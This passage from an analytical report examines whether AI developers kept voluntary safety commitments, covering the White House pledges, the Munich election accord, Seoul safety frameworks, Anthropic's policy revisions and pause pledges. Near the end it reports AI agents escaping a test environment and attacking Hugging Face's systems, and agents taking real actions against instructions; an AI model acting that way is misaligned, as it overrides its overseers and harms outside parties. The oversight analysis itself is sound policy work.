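Some of the credited work also predates the promises. Meta earned two points for a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and a free course it built with Georgia Tech, and the researchers cite Meta documents from 2022 for both. Salesforce earned its child-protection point for its part in a task force described in a 2019 document. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that companies would already red-team their models before release, and that several already published some information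 about them while holding back the rest.

Asking the companies directly did not settle the matter either. For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each one, and all but Inflection answered. She found progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, outside reporting of weaknesses and public reporting. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (2024) summarises her main reservation, that it was unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have taken the same steps without them. Her article relied on brief replies from companies and the later study relied on published documents, but their findings largely agree.

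The Biden administration was more satisfied. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, said that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a system card with each major new system (Miller 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players*). The scores partly support his claim. Most signatories published some such document, but many of the documents left out test results. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital-rights group, complained to Transformer that outsiders did not know what the companies' red-teaming had tested for or found.

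The original signatories also sent updates to Miller, who noticed that none of them contained the word "audit". Former employees had meanwhile warned senators that the pressure to earn a return on huge investments would weaken voluntary promises. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the senators that his former teams there no longer existed.

If the commitments changed what the companies did, the most likely examples are steps they started around the time they signed. Four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum in the month of the announcement, and the commitments asked companies to join or set up such a body. Google and Microsoft created or extended bug bounties for AI in 2023. The timing suggests that the commitments may have prompted these steps, but the companies may have already been planning them and agreed to the wording because it suited them.

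### The Munich election accord

Researchers had many of the same problems when they checked another set of promises. In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Among other things, they promised to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content, assess their models for election risks, detect and respond to deceptive material, and be open with the public about their work. They made these promises to the public, so the accord is not strictly a voluntary commitment to a government, but US senator Mark Warner asked whether they had kept it.

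A year later, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, assessed the results. It used three occasions on which companies could report their progress: a letter from Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and the center's own request that December. About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half submitted an update to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the center. Across all three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the eight promises. One of the promises was openness, so a company that reported nothing was breaking it.

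Many of the answers lacked detail. X, the social media platform, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific measure. Google, by contrast, listed information panels for voters and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. The center accepted all the companies' claims as true because outsiders had no way to check them under the accord.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) gave the same rating, "commitment not met", to companies that had done nothing and companies that had not replied. Companies received 65.5 percent of those ratings because they submitted no report. A low rating therefore often means that a company did not reply and is little evidence of what it did. To offset this, the center used each company's best rating from the three occasions as its final score.

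The reviewers had a better way than Wang and colleagues of handling promises that did not apply to a company. They marked such promises "not applicable", so Arm, which designs processors, was not expected to have a policy on political deepfakes and got no credit for lacking one. Under the same rule, Inflection would have lost the four points it received by default.

The accord also shows how hard it is to tell whether a company acted because of a promise or was already doing so. The Brennan Center (2025) rated Adobe as having met the promise on identifying AI-generated content, citing its part in founding two provenance groups in 2019. Adobe got only partial credit on detecting deceptive content, because it thinks detection tools are not yet accurate enough and prefers to work on provenance. This may be a reasonable technical judgement, but the accord had no standard for deciding whether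 it excused the company.

It is even harder to say whether the accord reduced harm. The center concedes that nobody has directly tied a major election result to AI-generated disinformation, and nobody knows how much more of it voters would have seen without the promises. Companies also got good publicity as soon as they signed, whatever they did afterwards. For future accords, the center proposes that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by outside experts. In June 2026, Verified Voting (2026) published an open letter requesting that technology companies commit to the accord for future elections and to regular transparency reports.

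### Clearer and narrower promises

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations based on their results. Governments should word commitments precisely, with a definite goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They should tailor commitments to particular companies, or to roles such as developing models, instead of asking every signatory for the same things. They should also require public reports that let outsiders check what companies have done.

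The researchers offer Anthropic's website as a model for such reports because one page lists each of the company's promises beside the steps it has taken. Such pages are useful, but companies can be too generous when they assess themselves. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers rejected the claim because the promise required more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence that it rewards outside reports, but had not said whether the bounty covered its AI systems.

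The White House had already followed part of this advice in September 2024, when it obtained further promises about sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed. These promises deal with one kind of harm and vary by company. Meta and Microsoft, for example, have different duties because they run different kinds of platform. Wang and colleagues did not score companies on these promises, so their study cannot show whether the narrower wording led to better compliance.

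## The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

The White House commitments of 2023 had no deadlines, so a company could keep working towards most of them indefinitely. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. One of these commitments was to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

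### What a framework must contain

The commitments, which AGORA reproduces in full, have eight numbered paragraphs. In the first six, which describe the framework, the companies promise to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, including before deployment
- set thresholds, meaning danger levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how they chose them
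- describe how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by guarding its weights
- describe what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying it
- keep investing in their ability to do these things
- assign staff and enough resources to the work

In the last two paragraphs, companies promise to be public about how they are carrying out the other six, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their models.

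Most of the scheme depends on the thresholds, and the text sets a demanding standard for them: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Companies must also give specific examples of situations they would find intolerable. The other requirements are much less precise than the deadline. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, so each company decides whether to assess a model during training and whether to consult its home government about thresholds. A company may also withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company itself makes that judgment.

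Two Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, and two American companies, Magic and Nvidia, signed later. The British government last added names to its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, though the companies may have agreed earlier. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had been the only Chinese signatory in Seoul. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

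### Who published, and when

METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 it included frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Six others had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* gives a figure of eight non-publishers, which is the total when IBM and Samsung are added to the six.

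Whether a company met the deadline depends on when it first published its framework. Most of the dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects every public version of the twelve frameworks that Zhu could retrieve.

| First framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul announcement | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
| Summer 2024 | Naver (17 June), Magic (2 July) |
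| The week before the Paris summit | Meta (3 February 2025), G42 (6 February), Microsoft (8 February), Amazon (9 February) |
| During the summit, 10–11 February | xAI (10 February, in draft), Cohere (11 February) |
| After the summit | Nvidia (17 February) |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

If the deadline was the opening of the summit, nine companies met it and xAI had a draft. If it was the end, eleven of the 20 signatories (55 percent) met it, and Nvidia missed it by six days. xAI was six months late if drafts don't count, because it did not publish a final version until 20 August 2025.

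No company has published a first framework since Nvidia. Zhu still counted twelve companies with published frameworks in September 2026, 19 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, recorded in July 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework.

The dates are also some evidence that the promise changed what companies did, which was hard to show in the White House case. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before they made the promise, and DeepMind's appeared four days before the announcement. But seven of the twelve companies published their first framework between 3 and 17 February 2025, and that cluster is hard to explain without the deadline. Some of the seven might have written a framework eventually, but the promise almost certainly brought the documents forward. The dates don't show whether the companies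 then treated their models differently.

Counts made at the time were harsher. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories just after the deadline and gave six of them an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, summarises the same tracker as showing that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. Ten of the original 16 had published something by then, so the tracker evidently marked four documents as incomplete. METR's count also involved some judgement. METR still listed Nvidia as a non-publisher for a while in early 2025, after the date Zhu gives for Nvidia's document, either because METR had missed it or because it didn't at first accept it as a framework.

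### The companies that did not publish

American signatories were more likely than others to publish a framework. Nine of the eleven did, all except IBM and Inflection. Only three of the nine other signatories did: Cohere from Canada, Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. None of the three Chinese signatories published one.

But companies from the same country also behaved differently. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre that makes the Falcon models, are both in Abu Dhabi. G42 had help with its framework from SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in managing AI risk. Company size explains the differences even less. Magic, a small start-up that builds coding models, published seven months early, while Samsung, one of the largest companies on the list, has published only its on-device framework.

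The undertaking to publish a framework has no exception for a company that falls behind. Some companies that haven't published one could still argue that the promise no longer concerns them, because the commitments cover only frontier models. 01.AI has moved away from training the largest models. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. But Inflection signed the commitments in Seoul two months after those hires. The argument also doesn't help MiniMax, Mistral or Zhipu, which have gone on releasing major models.

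Mistral may have an unpublished framework, since it signed the EU's code of practice, which requires developers of the riskiest models to give one to the EU's AI Office. That would not keep the Seoul promise, which was to publish one. Zhipu hasn't produced the framework it promised, although its chief executive signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and the company answered the Future of Life Institute's long survey. The institute's reviewers thought that Zhipu mostly defers to Chinese regulators, and one called this approach to highly advanced AI "complete passivity".

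### Whether the frameworks meet the text

A framework can be published on time and still lack what the company promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks element by element. All twelve had some arrangement for accountability and for updates, and eleven covered the security of model weights. By METR's reading, only nine contained capability thresholds, the one element that every framework plainly had to include. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. On this stricter test, nine of the 20 signatories, or 45 percent, delivered what they promised.

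It is debatable whether even those nine have thresholds an outsider could check. For biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold is "meaningful" help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is extra expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Two companies could run the same tests on the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it had crossed the threshold, because the baselines differ and neither "meaningful" nor "severe" is a number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that a company can therefore justify releasing a model quickly while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its competitors.

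The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues grades the frameworks in the most detail. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, where 25 means a partial treatment with few details and 75 a thorough one with minor gaps. A phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

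The median framework scored 18 percent, and no company reached 35. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Almost none described a way to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent, so the low scores can't be explained only by a lack of known methods.

The 18 percent does not measure how much of the Seoul promise companies have kept. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, and it rewards having a chief risk officer and an internal audit, which the Seoul text does not require. The low marks for risk tolerance relate to the promise more directly, since the signatories agreed to say what risks they would find intolerable. The study also takes each document at face value, so a company that set its thresholds far too high would still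 get credit for having them, and one with strong private practices but a thin document would score badly. G42's third place also calls for some caution because, as the researchers disclose, SaferAI helped write its framework.

xAI shows how far a framework can be from practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. It had also promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card.

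### Changing the framework afterwards

The signatories may revise their approaches if they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. To test these explanations, Zhu broke successive versions of seven companies' frameworks into 710 individual commitments and marked whether each had been strengthened, weakened, moved, dropped or left unchanged. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would know about each important change.

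When a revision came with an account of the changes, 64 percent of the important changes were not properly identifiable from it. Companies mentioned about half of these only as part of a broad class, for instance by reporting that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. They did not mention the rest, which made up 30 percent of all important changes. Changes that loosened a commitment were not identifiable 70 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for changes that tightened one.

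One threshold in Google DeepMind's framework, for example, had covered AI that speeds up research substantially, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Meta made a smaller edit, but it had a larger effect because it left the company's framework narrower than its Seoul promise. By 28 March 2025, less than two months after publishing the framework, Meta had replaced it with a file that had the same version number but omitted the words "match or" from the statement of which models it covered. The Seoul definition of frontier AI includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

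Zhu found that 75 percent of changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, but this figure excludes 173 newly added commitments. Counting them lowers the share to just under half. The coding also calls for some caution, because Claude models did the first pass and every reliability check, no person besides Zhu coded the texts independently, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, though the finding about the direction of changes held when the coder changed.

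Most of these quiet changes probably don't breach the Seoul text, which requires public updates with reasons but not a list of every edit. xAI more clearly failed to comply. It has revised its framework four times, including one revision between drafts, and Zhu found no public account of any of them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety frameworks as part of a wider assessment. The July 2026 edition, the fourth, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protecting whistleblowers. The institute's staff gathered public documents, press reports and answers to a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their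 grades.

The index borrows SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, so its grades are a second opinion on much the same material rather than an independent check.

| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Index grade for frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | not covered |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | not covered |
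| Amazon | 18% | not covered |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | not covered |
| Magic | 11% | not covered |
| Naver | 10% | not covered |
| Cohere | 8% | not covered |

Four companies in the index have no framework. Mistral and DeepSeek got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai signed them and broke its promise, but got the same grade as Alibaba.

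Unlike the other studies, the index also records whether companies are carrying out their frameworks. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their policies into operation, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. This is weak evidence. Anthropic's entry rests on the company's own survey answer, and the institute says it cannot verify company claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. xAI didn't return the survey and, according to the same index, has no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. The institute also campaigns on these issues, and one indicator gives companies credit for endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised.

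### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most public test of the Seoul promises about openness came in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card. Google said the model beat rival systems by "meaningful margins", and within days had opened it to all its free users. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google appeared to have broken the Seoul commitments, the G7 code and its promises to the White House. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

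The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, put its length at six pages, and TIME counted eight, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document, which reported that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name any.

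On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and objected that Google still hadn't said whether the UK's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had examined the model. Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It now listed the institute and three private groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, as testers, but told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

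Google has a reasonable defence on the missing card. The Seoul signatories promised to report their models' capabilities and limits publicly but set no deadline, and Google reported them within five weeks. Its other defence was weaker. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said in April that there was no card yet because the release was "experimental". The commitments contain no such category, and the word hardly fits a release that hundreds of millions of people can use.

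The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Companies promised to explain how governments and others take part in assessing their models, but for five months Google's publications did not show whether any government had done so. Google arguably broke that promise, then corrected this under pressure from the press and parliamentarians. The letter demanded a definition of deployment as the moment the public gets access, a fixed timetable for safety reports, and the names of all testers with the dates of their tests. These demands would have closed the gaps in the wording.

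OpenAI also released products in 2025 without a safety report. In February it launched Deep Research, its tool for writing long research reports, and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That reading fits the Seoul definition of frontier AI, so a developer selling several models can apply the promise only to the best of them.

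## Promises to stop when a model is too dangerous

Besides agreeing to publish safety frameworks, which takes some staff time, companies that signed the Seoul text made a promise that could require them to give up a product. In the fourth paragraph, which AGORA reproduces, they agree to set out what they will do if a model's risks reach their thresholds. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risks back down. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, singled out this clause for praise when the companies signed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four of the companies that made such a promise, or pause pledge, have since weakened or dropped it in their own frameworks.

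### How a pause pledge works

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from the opening section, chooses as its threshold a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Its pledge would then work in four steps:

1. Alder publishes the threshold and the safeguards that a model would need on reaching it.
2. During training and before release, Alder tests whether the model can give that kind of help.
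3. If it can, Alder adds the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the weights.
4. If the safeguards are missing or don't work, Alder holds back the model, and perhaps stops training it, until they do.

A company that reaches a threshold therefore need not stop if its safeguards are ready. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for models that might have crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, instead of stopping.

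The second step is harder than it looks. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, which also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that a stronger model is available by the time they finish.

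The company itself settles these doubts, and the people who decide whether to halt are often the ones who would have to explain the lost revenue. Under the Seoul text, signatories may continue if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

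### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which grew stricter as models became more capable. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's pledge that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. People later disagreed about how firm this promise had been, which made the word "implicitly" important.

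The table lists the revisions that affected the pledge, mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and adapt on its own would now prompt more tests, where it had previously triggered stronger safeguards automatically |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
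| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing weights |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic removed the pledge to pause |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate |

Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are persuasive. For instance, it argued that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. But Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

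The company has also admitted to small breaches, which is more than most signatories have offered. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls from the policy's first year, including a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 then extended the interval to six months. The company said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, which is plausible.

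Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version lists safeguards in two columns, the first for what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. The second lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The second column now includes security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the model weights.

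In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company describes as targets, not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, estimate the overall danger from its models and explain why the company is going ahead. If that decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already about as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report. A report must have an outside reviewer only if it covers a model that could greatly speed up research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge its conclusions.

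### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". It also blamed ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation, and argued that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that the highest level of protection for model weights was "currently not possible".

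Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report another of Anthropic's arguments, that a pledge to pause gives a company a reason not to admit it has reached a threshold. The events of February 2026 show how this could happen. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI that could do the work of a junior researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the RSP removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Under the old rule, if a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risks. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it wasn't hiding the problem.

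Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and stop, keep the pledge but use an exception to continue, or drop the pledge openly and publish more. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Their main worry is that companies that copied Anthropic's framework will also drop the pledge, but without the added reporting.

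The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, however, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any developer's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund accept part of this criticism, since Anthropic had let people believe that the pledge was binding. Anthropic also dropped the pledge before keeping it required any sacrifice, which made it easier to be open about the change but means nobody can find out whether the company would have kept it.

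### When restraint depends on rivals

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's pledge allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 made this exception much wider, so that it applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the American government to regulate.

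OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar changes. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards, and to stop developing any model that it still rated "critical" with those safeguards. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

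Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, was looser from the start. If a model neared a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either take additional precautions or pause development or deployment. In the February 2025 version, Google added that its decision to adopt the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. In its own first framework, published the same month, Meta promised more bluntly to stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level if it could not reduce the risk.

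Under the old exception, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals lagged. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it begins with weaker promises and strengthens them in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe, it will delay development, but only while it keeps that lead. It will also delay if it can't match its competitors' safety cases and has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong one.

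These clauses depend on information that companies rarely have. A developer doesn't know what its rivals are training or how well they guard it, and Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell whether a clause applies. The clauses can also be circular. Suppose Alder will stop only if Birch stops, and Birch will stop only if Alder does. Both companies keep their promises whether both stop or neither does. Unless each can see that the other has stopped, the more likely outcome is that neither stops.

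### Whether the revisions broke the Seoul promise

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported in its AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited competitors' behaviour. The index's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts. One reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now planned to release systems even if this was "demonstrably unsafe". Russell's claim is harsh, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But Anthropic's policy does allow it to release a model that it considers dangerous in absolute terms if it explains why the benefits justify the risk.

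The four companies' replies are hard to find. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* includes a response only from Mistral, which was not one of the four and objected that the index penalises developers who release their weights. Axios also notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. That is a reason to be cautious about the grades, but anyone can see the change in the companies' texts by comparing the versions. Anthropic had already defended the change in February, telling Business Insider, according to Firstpost, that it reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

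A company may lawfully rewrite its own safety framework, but it made the Seoul promise to governments, and it is unclear whether it can revise that too. The promise allows companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve if they publicly explain why. The halt clause is in paragraph IV, so a company could read this as permission to revise the clause itself. It could also argue that it sets its own thresholds, and that nothing prevents it from defining an intolerable risk as one greater than rivals' models already pose.

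On a narrower reading, companies may change how they meet the eight undertakings but must still meet them. This seems closer to the purpose of the text, since otherwise any signatory could cancel any promise with a blog post. The halt clause makes no exception for what competitors do. The same paragraph commits companies to processes under which they continue only if the remaining risk stays below the thresholds, which Anthropic's version 3.0 no longer guarantees. On the narrower reading, Anthropic stopped fully complying with that paragraph in February 2026, although it may never have released a model that the halt clause prohibited. The same problem applies to OpenAI and Google to the extent that they rely on their exceptions.

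No signatory is known to have kept developing a model after concluding that it could not control the model's risk. No one could show a breach unless the company itself had reached that conclusion. The nearest case is xAI's Grok 4. Its test results exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework, but crossing a threshold calls for safeguards first and a halt only if those safeguards fail.

### Halts in 2026

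Companies did stop work in 2026, but for other reasons. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that OpenAI also suspended work on its next major model, Astra. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had also paused training, after its agents took real actions against instructions. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

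These halts show that developers can stop when they want to. But the July pause came after OpenAI had lost control of its agents, whereas a pause pledge relies on a company stopping because of test results, before anything goes wrong.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 was different because no incident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the security and alignment standards it must meet before training, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse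 improved.

Anthropic set a standard, found that it fell short and waited, as a company would under a pause pledge. But its policy no longer required this, so the delay didn't fulfill any commitment. Nine months earlier, the company had argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic can reconcile the two positions because a six-week delay is short enough for it to stay among the leaders. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

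The delay probably does little to slow the field, because Anthropic's rivals can keep training. It may do more good by making Anthropic's next model safer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that developers can build it safely. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This pledge to pause has no threshold or test, so it is closer to a general principle. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

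### The antitrust obstacle to stopping together

If stopping alone achieves little, companies could stop together. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). In September Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, but acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

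A joint pause could break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm, but treat some as illegal whatever their purpose. Agreements to limit output are usually in the second group, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop making and releasing products. A company that pauses alone raises little concern because it has made no agreement with competitors. The Seoul clause is probably safe for the same reason, since each company promised governments that it would stop at its own thresholds.

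Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defense as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. Notifying rivals, checking on them and punishing defectors would help make a pause work, but these actions would also be the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

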